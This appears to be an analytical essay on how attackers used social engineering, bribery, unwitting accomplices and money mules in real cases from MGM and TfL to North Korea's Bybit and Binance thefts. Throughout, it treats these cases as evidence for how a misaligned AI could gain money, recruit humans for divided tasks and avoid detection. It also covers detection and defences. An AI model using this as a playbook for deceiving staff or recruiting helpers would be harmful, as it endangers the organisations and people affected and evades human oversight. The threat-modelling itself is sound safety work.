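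MGM reportedly refused to pay. A popular account from vx-underground, a website that collects malicious software, says that the ransomware gang ALPHV found an employee on LinkedIn and needed only a ten-minute call to the help desk. MGM's loss figures don't confirm this account. ALPHV later said that it had encrypted more than 100 of the machines that ran MGM's other servers. If so, the call was a small part of the work, because somebody had to turn one employee's login into control of those machines.

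The attack disrupted bookings, room keys and slot machines. MGM put the loss at about $100 million in its filing *Results of Operations and Financial Condition* (2023), and reported that 88% of its rooms were occupied that September, down from 93% a year earlier. S&P Global's *What We've Learned About Cybersecurity Risk Following Recent Attacks* (2023) reported that the loss was about a tenth of what the affected business earned in the same quarter of 2022, and that MGM spent less than $10 million more on one-off costs. MGM didn't expect a material effect on its results for the year.

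The attackers did about $110 million of damage to MGM and may have got nothing for it, while they got about $15 million from Caesars without closing a casino. How much they made depended mostly on whether the victim chose to pay.

### Transport for London, Marks & Spencer and Clorox

In 2024, two teenagers broke into the systems of Transport for London (TfL), which runs most of the city's public transport. Owen Flowers, 17, was working from his grandmother's home, and Thalha Jubair, 18, from his parents' flat. They started with partial login details for employees from criminal marketplaces, but also had to get someone to reset the second step of the login. This took several attempts, according to an official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *"Selfish Bravado" Behind TfL Cyber-Attack*.

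If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one reset. Staff can make this much harder by recording each refusal and warning the colleague who takes the next call.

After the reset, the pair worked up to 16 hours a day to get more powerful permissions. They had access from 31 August to 3 September. The attack left 148 systems unusable, and all 27,000 employees had to go to an office for a new password, according to the National Crime Agency's *Two sentenced for hacking Transport for London* (2026). The attack and recovery cost TfL £29 million, and TfL claimed another £10 million in lost income.

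A prosecutor told the court that Flowers and Jubair could have shut TfL down completely if it hadn't disconnected its own systems. The National Crime Agency estimated that a shutdown could have cost the UK economy up to £56 billion. The UK produces about that much in a week, so the estimate presumably assumes a very long disruption. The pair don't seem to have made any money from TfL. The judge thought their main motive was "selfish bravado", and they had streamed some of the attack to an audience.

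The attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025 did far more financial damage. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers got in by impersonating someone, and that a third party was involved. The company noticed about two days later. It stopped taking online orders for around six weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and other savings. Norman wouldn't say whether the company had paid a ransom. British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 that July.

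Attackers used a similar reset to enter the Co-op, another British retailer, but the company detected them about an hour later, according to Imber. The Co-op shut down parts of its network before they could use ransomware. The attackers still copied data on 6.5 million members, and the Co-op said the attack reduced its first-half profit by £80 million. Early detection probably reduced the loss, but the two businesses differ too much for a comparison of their losses to show by how much.

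The American bleach manufacturer Clorox is suing its former contractor, Cognizant, for $380 million over an attack in August 2023. It alleges that Cognizant's help-desk agents gave a caller new passwords and reset the second step of his login without checking who he was, and that the caller then did the same with the account of an IT security employee. Clorox says it has recordings. If the allegation is true, the caller hardly had to persuade anyone, because the agents didn't check his identity.

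Cognizant says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, not to manage cybersecurity, and that it performed those services reasonably. The $380 million figure is Clorox's claim, and Clorox has a reason to blame the help desk for as much of the damage as possible. A court might attribute some of the damage to weak defences elsewhere in Clorox.

### Calls to financial firms in 2026

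The most important case of 2026 was a wave of phone calls from people posing as IT staff, who told employees that they had to update their login settings and sent them to fake login pages. By early February, companies including Panera Bread, SoundCloud, Match Group and Crunchbase had lost data, according to Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters flip the script on MFA in new data theft attacks* (2026). ShinyHunters, an extortion group, took credit for many of the thefts, though investigators think that several groups were using the same methods.

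In the summer, callers turned to financial firms. Between 6 and 10 July, they accessed the cloud systems of Apollo Global Management, a large investment firm, and took personal data, including social security numbers. According to Mondaq's *Hackers Are Calling*, Reuters reported that the same campaign had targeted dozens of financial firms, including Blackstone, KKR and Moody's, with demands of $750,000 to $3 million per victim. Some of these firms may not have been breached, and nobody has published how many paid.

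In this campaign, callers got into several well-funded companies within months, but they mostly took files and demanded money to keep them private. Crunchbase refused to pay and the thieves published its data, but its daily operations continued normally, according to Computer Weekly's *Wave of ShinyHunters vishing attacks spreading fast*. None of the published accounts describes the callers moving an investment firm's money or taking over its decisions.

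Cisco's incident response team studied similar calls between July and September. The callers seemed to know little beyond names and email addresses, and they approached people at various levels rather than targeting administrators. A Cisco researcher concluded that they were "primarily seeking any susceptible user", according to Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026). This is much like the approach people imagine an AI would take. One call ended in ransomware because the caller could start from an ordinary employee's computer.

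Deceiving an employee isn't always enough to get into a company's applications. On 22 August, attackers phoned several employees of the cybersecurity company ReliaQuest, pretending to be a named member of its security team. One employee entered a password and approved the login. ReliaQuest says the attackers could see a dashboard listing its applications but couldn't open any, because its systems accepted only devices they already trusted. ShinyHunters published screenshots to show that it had broken in, as reported in Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* (2026). But the screenshots seem to show an employee's login account, which ReliaQuest had already admitted losing. The company has an interest in making the incident sound minor, so how far the attackers got isn't quite settled.

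Such calls can still be lucrative over time. In November, police in Ukraine and the FBI arrested four members of a gang that had posed as IT support and extorted $40.5 million from at least 28 companies, according to Markovic (2026), *Ukraine arrests key members of ransomware gang that extorted $40.5 million*. The average was at most about $1.4 million per company.

### Bribed agents and a faked meeting

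Criminals who attacked Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, bribed support agents at its overseas contractors instead of deceiving them. The agents copied customers' details, including names, addresses, images of identity documents and parts of social security numbers. The theft affected 69,461 people. In May 2025 the criminals demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. It estimated the incident would cost between $180 million and $400 million, including repayments to customers the criminals had tricked.

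The agents could see customers' details but couldn't move customers' money, so the criminals couldn't take any cryptocurrency directly. They had to use the details to pose as Coinbase and deceive customers one at a time, as in an ordinary scam.

Bribery is riskier to attempt than deception. A caller who fails to deceive a help-desk agent may just sound like a confused employee, but an offer of money for customer records is plainly criminal, and anyone who refuses it can report it. Afterwards, though, a bribed agent has much more reason to keep quiet than a deceived one, who may raise the alarm as soon as she realises what has happened. This may help explain why the Coinbase theft went on for so long. Coinbase dated the breach to December 2024, more than four months before the ransom demand, although it had caught and dismissed some of the agents in the meantime. Police in India arrested a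 former support agent in December 2025.

The engineering firm Arup lost money more directly. In early 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office got a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud, but was reassured by a video meeting with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million, or $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

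Hong Kong police thought the criminals had prepared the video beforehand from existing footage, so it probably didn't involve an AI holding a live conversation. The fake colleagues mattered because they seemed to provide independent confirmation, even though the same criminals controlled every face in the meeting. A rule requiring a second approval from outside the meeting would have been harder for them to satisfy.

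Arup said the criminals hadn't broken into any of its systems. They didn't need to, because the employee could already send money and believed the transfers were legitimate.

### What each case yielded

The table compares the cases. Many of the entries are uncertain, especially the number of people who complied, because companies rarely publish it.

| Case | People who complied | Time to detection | Attackers' gain | Victim's loss | Arrests |
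| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter, 2020 | Four | Same day as the takeovers | About $118,000, plus sales of accounts | Not published | Three people charged after 16 days; another arrest a year later |
| Caesars, 2023 | At least one, at a contractor | One day | Reportedly about $15 million | The ransom and other expenses | A teenager in 2025, over attacks on Las Vegas casinos |
| MGM, 2023 | Reportedly one | A few days | None known | About $110 million | A teenager in England in 2024 |
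| Clorox, 2023 | At least one, allegedly | Unclear | None known | $380 million claimed | Unclear |
| Arup, 2024 | One | About a week | $25 million | $25 million | None announced at the time |
| TfL, 2024 | Probably at least one | Within three days | None known | £39 million | One person three days after the attack; two jailed in 2026 |
| Coinbase, 2024–25 | Several, bribed | Months | No ransom; an unknown sum from customers | $180 million to $400 million, estimated | At least one former agent |
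| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | At least one | About two days | Not disclosed | About £300 million before insurance | Four people after 12 weeks |
| Apollo, 2026 | At least one | Unclear | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unclear |

The second column strongly supports the claim that a few people can be enough, since none of these attacks needed more than a handful to get started. But people discuss these cases because the attackers succeeded. Most companies have no reason to announce that a help-desk agent refused a suspicious reset request, so the cases can't show how often such requests work.

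Victims often lost far more than the attackers are known to have gained. MGM, TfL and Marks & Spencer lost money mainly because they couldn't operate normally, and none of that money went to the attackers. This might not matter to an AI that wanted to hurt or delay a particular organisation. An AI that wanted resources would have got $25 million from Arup and, as far as anyone knows, nothing from TfL, although its access to TfL would have been far more dangerous.

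How much the deceived person contributed also varied a lot. At Arup, the deceived employee carried out the whole theft. At Twitter, deceived employees gave the hackers access to tools that did nearly everything the hackers wanted. At TfL, a reset gave two skilled hackers a starting point that most people would not have known how to use. An AI that was good at talking but bad at hacking would therefore do best with people who can directly pay, publish or approve something. If it was also good at hacking, it could do much more with an ordinary employee's login, but it would have less need to deceive anyone, since it could sometimes break in through a software flaw.

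Attackers rarely kept their access for long once they started to use it. Twitter took its accounts back within days, and TfL disconnected its network. The Coinbase theft lasted longer, but it depended on agents who had to keep their jobs while stealing. These attackers mostly wanted quick money or attention, so they had to do something noticeable. An AI that only tried to stay hidden on a company's servers might avoid notice for longer, but using them heavily would create unexplained costs and traffic.

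Police caught several of the attackers partly because the attackers were careless. According to The Hacker News' *Two Scattered Spider Hackers Get 5.5 Years Each* (2026), Flowers had kept videos of Jubair moving through TfL's systems and was attacking two American healthcare organisations when officers arrived at his home. An AI might make fewer such mistakes, and police couldn't arrest it, but they could seize its servers, freeze its accounts and arrest the people helping it.

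The effect of the arrests is unclear. The National Crime Agency says its action against Flowers and Jubair effectively halted Scattered Spider, and that Microsoft confirmed the arrests had badly weakened the group. But other callers kept using similar methods. After police arrested two alleged members of ShinyHunters in September 2026, the group's website went offline. By 16 November, stolen data was appearing under a new name, Inception, and researchers at the login company Okta linked it to callers active since March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Inception Extortion Brand Tied to SSO Vishing Campaign*. Okta also found that the callers' tools couldn't get past phishing-resistant logins.

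## Accomplices who do not know the plan

The employees who helped the attackers at Twitter and Arup thought they were doing their jobs. Many plans also need errands outside anyone's normal work, such as collecting a parcel, renting a building or passing on stolen money, and most people would refuse if they knew the purpose. Criminals and intelligence services therefore often compartmentalise a plan, dividing it into tasks so that no one who performs a task can see the whole.

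### What dividing a plan gains and costs

Suppose a plan consists of five errands, and one person in 10 million would knowingly carry out all of it. An AI that asked 10,000 people would have a 0.1% chance of finding anyone. But perhaps one person in 1,000 would do a given errand without knowing its purpose. If the AI asked 2,000 people about each errand, it would have an 86% chance of finding someone for any one of them and a 48% chance for all five. These rates are invented, but whenever people are much more willing to do the parts than the whole, dividing the plan helps a lot.

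The helpers then have to do the errands properly. If each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, all five succeed only 33% of the time. The AI could hire two people for each errand, which raises the chance to 82% if one success per errand is enough. But then ten people could get caught or talk to the police instead of five.

Dividing a plan also makes more work for the planner, who has to write instructions that make sense on their own, pass the results of one task to whoever does the next, and check that helpers have done what they claim. And a helper who doesn't know the purpose often can't tell when the instructions are wrong.

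People who don't know what their work is for can work more slowly and make dangerous mistakes. At Los Alamos, during the wartime project to build the first atomic bombs, the US army had young technicians run calculations without telling them what the numbers were for. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that they solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine in three months, because they started inventing better methods and no longer needed much supervision. Feynman may have exaggerated, and other changes may explain some of the improvement. He also recalled that workers at a uranium plant, who didn't know what the material could do, were storing it dangerously until a visiting physicist noticed.

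An AI could probably supervise helpers more easily than a human planner could, since it could answer questions from hundreds of people at any hour. But it would know about the physical world mostly from what the helpers told it or photographed, so it could correct only the mistakes it learned about.

### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

At Kuala Lumpur's airport on 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader. He died soon afterwards. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they thought they were playing a prank for a hidden-camera show, The Independent reported. Their lawyers argued that four North Korean men had duped them.

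If this is true, the cover story was well chosen. Touching a stranger's face and hurrying away would normally seem very odd, but a prank show might ask for it. The women also said the men had earlier paid them to play similar pranks on other people, which would have made the fatal request seem routine.

In August 2018, after the prosecution had presented its case, the judge refused to acquit the women. He didn't believe the prank story, because there was no hidden TV crew and nobody had tried to let Kim in on the joke. Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018) reports that he thought there was enough evidence to infer that the women and four North Korean suspects had joined a "well-planned conspiracy", but too little to show that it was a political assassination. Malaysiakini reported that he had found only a prima facie case, meaning the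 evidence was strong enough to require an answer from the defence.

The court never heard that answer. In March 2019, after lobbying by the Indonesian government, prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against Aisyah without explaining why. In April they accepted Huong's guilty plea to the lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means, and she went free in May. So no court gave a final verdict on whether the women knew what they were doing.

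The case therefore can't prove that someone can trick strangers into a killing, though it is probably the best-known possible example. The women's part also lasted only a few seconds. Other people had to obtain a banned chemical weapon, find out when Kim would be at the airport and get the four men out of the country the same day. The men escaped arrest, but dividing the plan didn't hide who was behind it for long. Within two weeks, Malaysian police had identified the poison and named North Korean suspects.

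### Money mules

Unwitting help is much more common in money laundering. A scammer needs a bank account that doesn't lead back to him to receive his victims' payments, so he recruits a money mule, who usually keeps a share and passes the rest on. The job is easy to explain in a message and can look like ordinary work processing payments for a foreign company. Recruiters often promise mules easy cash, and many mules don't realise what part they are playing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Euro Police Arrest Over 100 Money Mules*, which covered a 2017 European police operation.

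Europol, the EU's police agency, runs these operations with banks and national police forces. The European Banking Federation (2021) published the results for 2021, followed by those for 2022 in *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and those for 2023 in *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*.

| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests |
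| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 |

These figures show that criminals can recruit mules by the thousand. Over the three years, police identified about 37 mules for every recruiter. One recruiter may manage dozens of mules, but police can also find mules more easily because the accounts are in their names.

There was about one arrest for every seven mules identified. Some of those arrested may have been recruiters, so fewer than one in seven mules may have been arrested. The others may still have had to stop, since a bank can close an account without waiting for an arrest.

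The counts don't show how many mules knew that the money was stolen. Presumably some believed the job was real, some suspected and preferred not to ask, and some knew. All of them have reason to tell the police they didn't know. For an AI that wanted to move money, it might not matter much whether a mule knew, as long as the mule passed the money on. But a mule who works out that the money is stolen may decide to keep it, and whoever sent it can hardly report the loss to the bank.

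### Sabotage for hire

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, people recruited over messaging apps have carried out arson, vandalism and spying in Europe. European governments blame Russian intelligence for these acts, but Russia denies it. The sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) describe one case in unusual detail.

On the night of 20 March 2024, a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, causing about £1.3 million of damage. Firms at the warehouse sent humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment to Ukraine. The Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation controlled by the Russian state, had commissioned the arson through accounts on the messaging app Telegram. Its contact was Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester, who knew whom he was working for. Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, who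 recruited his friend Nii Mensah, who brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. Asmena found a driver he knew through his mother.

The prosecution accepted that Reeves and the three arsonists didn't know the purpose of the fire until afterwards. The jury acquitted the driver of knowing involvement. But the arsonists knew they were committing arson, so dividing the plan hid only the customer and the motive from them. Mensah, who was off work with an injured leg, said Reeves had offered him £20,000. When he later learned what the fire had been for, he was still willing to consider similar jobs. In his case, at least, not knowing the purpose doesn't seem to have been why he agreed. The long chain probably did more to protect the people at the top, since no Russian had to enter Britain.

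Mensah streamed the fire live to Earl, but Wagner's representatives criticised the men's clumsy work and apparently refused to pay the full fee. There is no evidence that Mensah ever got his £20,000. Someone using one of the Wagner accounts told Earl that the next fire, including its time and place, would need their approval in advance.

More ambitious jobs went no further than planning. Earl and Reeves discussed kidnapping a Russian dissident and attacking his restaurant and wine shop in Mayfair. Earl agreed a price of £25,000 with another contact, Ashton Evans, who later told police that he had only pretended to go along with Earl to get a refund on some bad drugs. The judge thought Evans had hoped to make money from the attack. Earl could not reliably tell which recruits were serious. Police arrested him three weeks after the fire and the last two arsonists in August. The three arsonists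 received sentences of roughly eight to ten years.

In a German case, the helpers' tasks looked much more innocent. A man in Russian-occupied Mariupol asked a 30-year-old Ukrainian in Switzerland to have two parcels of car parts and GPS trackers sent to Ukraine. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Pakete mit GPS-Trackern*, the 30-year-old passed the job to a 22-year-old acquaintance in Konstanz, who ordered the parts and packed them with the trackers. A 25-year-old in Cologne then posted the parcels. Prosecutors said the trackers were meant to reveal the courier company's routes, so that the group could later send parcels that would catch fire.

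In August 2026, a court in Stuttgart sentenced the 30-year-old to one year and three months in prison and acquitted the other two (Muller, 2026, *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russia parcel plot*). The judges found no concrete plan to send incendiary parcels and no proof that the two younger men, who weren't paid, had thought they might be helping Russian intelligence. Flade (2026), in *Die Justiz und die „Wegwerf-Agenten“*, notes that posting the parcels wasn't in itself a crime, and that dividing the work makes it hard to prove what each person knew.

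### What the recruits have in common

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, worked with the think tank Globsec to study incidents linked to Russia in Europe. The resulting report, *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 people involved in them. About 95% of those people had no formal tie to Russian intelligence.

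The largest group among the 172 people came from former Soviet countries and had settled elsewhere in Europe. Most of this group were in their thirties to fifties, and many were unemployed or in debt. Only 11 of the 172 were under 18, and another 14 were between 18 and 21. About a quarter of the 172 had a criminal record. In *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026), a former Czech intelligence official explains that recruiters use Telegram to contact known criminals and people in personal difficulties.

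Nearly all of them wanted money. Recruiters often started with a simple task for very little pay and then offered more for harder tasks, though they sometimes paid nothing. According to research by the British defence institute RUSI, summarised by the Ukrainian news site Babel, pay ranged from a few dollars for vandalism to $10,000 for serious crimes such as murder.

Researchers don't have a good figure for how many recruits knew whom they were working for. In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, a German security official says that low-level agents often don't know whether their client is a criminal gang or a secret service. But ICCT classes 26 of the 172 as believers in the Russian cause, and all but one of them knew whom they were working for. ICCT counts Earl's group among the believers, although the judge thought that Earl's enthusiasm might have been role play and that his main motive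 was greed.

Some recruiters hide the real purpose by inventing another. Euromaidan Press' *From “easy money” to murder* (2026) describes recruiters in Ukraine who pose as Ukraine's own security service in calls. ICCT reports that after one failed arson attempt elsewhere, Russian handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. An invented purpose can appeal to people who would refuse the real one, but the recruiter needs to know something about them to choose one that suits them.

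*Russia's Crime Terror Nexus* reports that, in an earlier version of the same dataset, saboteurs had carried out 89 of 110 incidents and the authorities had foiled 21. This 81% is a poor estimate of how often such schemes work, because it leaves out both recruits who took an advance and did nothing and successful attacks that nobody has traced to Russia. It also counts small acts of vandalism along with major fires.

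The chance of getting caught is just as uncertain. ICCT's count of 172 people includes only those who were identified. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but ICCT lists 15 incidents in Germany over four years. Some of the 320 were probably accidents or unrelated crimes, but the authorities rarely find out who was responsible. The long sentences in court cases therefore don't show that most recruits go to prison.

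### Which tasks divide well

Moving money, delivering a parcel, renting a room and photographing a building each take only a few lines of instructions. People do such things every day for ordinary reasons, and the planner can check the result from far away with a bank balance, a tracking number or a picture. If one helper fails, another can usually try. Keeping a laptop at home for a remote worker one has never met is a similar task. Some AI agents have already tried to hire people for errands.

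Helpers can even fix some mistakes in such tasks. The man in Konstanz discovered that the courier company had no branch in his town, so he found someone in Cologne to post the parcels. He could solve this problem without knowing the purpose because he knew where the parcels had to go. But if the client had needed them to follow a particular route, he might have ruined the plan without noticing.

Renting a server is harder to delegate completely. The person who signs the contract usually remains responsible for the bills and can cancel it. An AI that ran on a server rented by a stranger would depend on that stranger to keep paying, answer questions from the provider and not sell the machine's contents. The AI would need someone it could trust for months, who is much harder to find than someone willing to spend ten minutes filling in a form.

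Skilled work is hard to divide because each step depends on what the last one revealed. The two teenagers who hacked Transport for London couldn't have handed each hour of their work to a different stranger without explaining most of what they had learned. Scam compounds leave the final payments to senior staff for similar reasons.

Checking the work can also take several people. In September 2024, a network run by Russian military intelligence tried twice to burn equipment at a Lithuanian manufacturer that supplied Ukraine. ICCT reports that two men made the first attempt and two others the second, but the second pair failed to set the equipment alight. The network also used an intermediary in Spain and sent a Cuban to assess the damage, so the two attempts involved at least six people.

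Asking the helper for proof is easier, but it creates evidence. A man in Cherkasy, Ukraine, set fire to railway signalling equipment in February 2026 and filmed it for his handler. The security service later seized a phone containing evidence that he had worked for Russia, and a court sentenced him to 15 years, according to UA.News' *Russian agent sentenced to 15 years for setting fire to Ukrzaliznytsia equipment* (2026).

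Sabotage suits unreliable helpers unusually well. Kinga Redlowska argues in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even a failed attack can spread fear and use up police time. So an AI that wanted to cause disruption could accept a high failure rate, but one that wanted to build or run something couldn't, because half a server room or a machine with the wrong part would be little use.

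### When someone sees enough of the parts

When each part of a compartmentalised plan looks innocent, sometimes nobody notices the whole. Parts that are recognised as crimes can also be hard to connect. RUSI's *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia’s ‘Disposable Agents’* points out that one agency may treat a warehouse fire as arson while another treats the surveillance of a military site as espionage. Both classifications are reasonable, but together they can hide the fact that the two acts belong to a single campaign.

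The Leyton fire shows how police can overcome this. Local officers investigated it at first, but then learned about another warehouse with the same Ukrainian owner, according to Inside Croydon (2025). Counter-terrorism police went on to uncover the link to Wagner. Ten days after the London fire, somebody had set fire to a warehouse in Spain belonging to one of the same companies. Two fires at the same company's warehouses in different countries were much harder to explain as ordinary crime than a single fire.

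Once investigators know what to look for, they can also treat an innocent-looking task differently. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* counts photographing infrastructure or carrying cash as sabotage when it forms part of a hostile operation, though that connection is hard to prove. Police can stop a plan without proving what every helper knew. They arrested the three men in the German parcel case in May 2025, about two months after the parcels went out and before anyone had sent one that could catch fire. The two acquittals don't show that the plan would have worked.

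Banks are often better placed than police to notice a pattern. A single transfer may look ordinary, but it looks suspicious when a student's account receives several thousand euros from strangers and sends the money abroad within the hour. Each bank sees only part of the chain, so Europol's operations rely on banks and police sharing information. The European Banking Federation says the 2021 operation produced reports of 7,000 fraudulent transactions and prevented €67.5 million in losses. Criminals respond by recruiting new money mules, and Infosecurity Magazine reported Europol's warning that they keep inventing new ways to do so.

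Suppliers can sometimes recognise a dangerous purpose from one part of a plan, and the commercial laboratories in Yudkowsky's scenario might be able to do so. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with sequences from known dangerous organisms, and check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. An order can still trigger a warning when the customer is sincere but mistaken about it, because the company checks the sequence as well as the customer's explanation.

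Not every company screens its orders, a company normally sees only its own, and comparing orders with known dangers works less well on something new. A very capable AI might be able to design something that nobody would recognise. If suppliers shared their records of suspicious orders, a customer refused by one couldn't simply try the next, but sharing them would raise problems of privacy and commercial secrecy.

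Dividing a plan into more parts reduces what each helper can see, but it also adds payments, messages and deliveries that somebody may connect. A planner can keep the parts separate by using different accounts, suppliers and helpers for each, but this requires more recruiting and supervision. Reusing a reliable helper saves that work, but the helper learns more of the plan each time, and police can learn more from the helper's phone if they find it.

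## North Korea's income from cybertheft and fake IT workers

The North Korean government is the closest real parallel to an isolated AI funding its plans through these methods, and it combines most of them. It deceives employees, gets strangers to run errands, and pays brokers to launder what it steals. The country is poor, and UN sanctions over its nuclear weapons cut it off from most trade and banking. Yet it has taken billions of dollars from foreign companies over the internet, and its two largest thefts began when it deceived a few employees.

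### The theft from Bybit

The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, required several employees to sign each transfer using software from another company, Safe. This rule should have stopped any one person from emptying Bybit's reserves. It is an example of shared authority, which means that two or more people must consent to an important action.

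The thieves reached Bybit through Safe, much as the attackers at Caesars and Coinbase went through contractors. On 4 February 2025, a Safe developer downloaded what looked like a stock-trading simulator, which infected his laptop. Investigators think somebody had probably tricked him into downloading it. He was one of very few people at Safe with his level of access, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The thieves copied digital tokens showing that he had already logged in, which let them into Safe's cloud systems without the second login step. They then altered the page that Bybit's staff used to sign transfers so that the money would go to a different address, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*.

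On 21 February, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved what looked like a routine transfer. According to Mint's *Why are North Korean hackers such good crypto-thieves?*, his chief financial officer phoned half an hour later to say that all the company's Ethereum, worth about $1.5 billion, was gone.

Zhou and his colleagues wanted to make an ordinary transfer, and their screens seemed to show one, so nobody had to persuade them to do anything unusual. Requiring several signatures gave little protection because every signer relied on the same altered page, much as the Arup employee relied on a meeting in which criminals controlled every other face.

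Five days after the theft, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI blamed a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor. By then the thieves had converted some of the money into Bitcoin and other currencies and spread it across thousands of addresses. Anyone can see these transfers on public ledgers, so launderers mix stolen funds with other people's and repeatedly swap currencies. Two months after the theft, Zhou said about 28% of the money had become untraceable and less than 4% was frozen.

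The thieves still need someone to exchange their cryptocurrency for ordinary money. North Korea relies on brokers in China and elsewhere to do this, according to *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which eleven governments set up after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's own panel. The team found that North Korea had used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money from thefts or IT work. RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) notes that the money can also pass through organised crime groups, human intermediaries and cash.

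### How much North Korea has stolen

The best-known yearly totals for North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Its 2025 total, republished by Asia Times, was $2.02 billion. The security company CertiK's *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* gives $2.06 billion, and the US State Department put the total at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). For 2026, the most useful figure is in TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*.

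| Year | Chainalysis | Other counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $661 million | More than $750 million (UN panel) |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | At least $1.19 billion (Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team) |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | More than $2 billion (US State Department) |
| 2026, to 30 October | No matching figure | $7.4 billion (TRM Labs) |

The totals differ because it is often unclear who carried out a theft. The monitoring team counts only thefts that its member governments can attribute to North Korea with high certainty. Chainalysis put the 2023 total at just over $1 billion and later cut it by about a third.

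The estimates differ more over longer periods. TRM Labs' figures imply that North Korea had stolen about $5.4 billion by the end of 2025, while Chainalysis put the total at over $6.7 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025*. TRM Labs counts 100 incidents since 2017. By early 2026, the independent researcher Taylor Monahan had counted 263 since 2016, including many small thefts from individuals that other lists leave out.

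All the counts depend heavily on a few huge thefts. Five of them make up $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion that TRM Labs counted. North Korea took about $643 million in the first half of 2026, well below the $1.7 billion it took in the same months of 2025, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). That was a poor guide to the year's total, because a single theft in October brought in nearly ten times as much as the whole first half.

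### From a job interview to $6.3 billion

The victim was Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. By its own account, summarised in Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed software the attackers had tampered with. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords. But the attackers had already learned his role and the names of his colleagues on the team that ran the company's wallets.

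In September they found a different Binance engineer on a genuine job site and offered him a post at a company that didn't exist. He had separate interviews with its supposed HR department and chief executive. As part of the assessment, he downloaded some code onto his work computer. The code contained malware that Binance's security tools didn't detect.

On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the computers of two wallet engineers, including the man they had reached in June. Nine days later they got Binance's own systems to authorise transfers out of its wallets. Most of the money left within about 20 minutes, although transfers continued for nearly four hours, according to Cybernews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 billion attack*.

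Two engineers had made mistakes, and only one of them had talked to the attackers. But as at Transport for London, deception gave skilled attackers only a starting point. They also needed new malware, a way to move from one computer to another, and a detailed understanding of how Binance approved payments.

Binance also says it detected and stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. These may have ranged from serious attacks to crude emails, so 1 in 58 isn't a reliable success rate, but they suggest that the attackers could fail dozens of times against the same company and keep trying.

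The theft was less profitable than it first appeared. Much of the stolen money was in stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise to keep them worth a dollar and can usually freeze them. Within a day, issuers and others had frozen nearly $2.7 billion, according to TRM Labs. But the thieves still held $2.4 billion in currencies with no issuer to freeze them. In November, US authorities got court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026). By early December, Binance had recovered only $27.8 million, according to Jeong, in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*.

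The FBI named TraderTraitor two days after the theft, and two tracing companies had already done so, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). North Korea denies responsibility. President Trump said, "We don't know if it's North Korea", as quoted in Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026). If North Korea was not responsible, the total for 2026 falls to about $1 billion.

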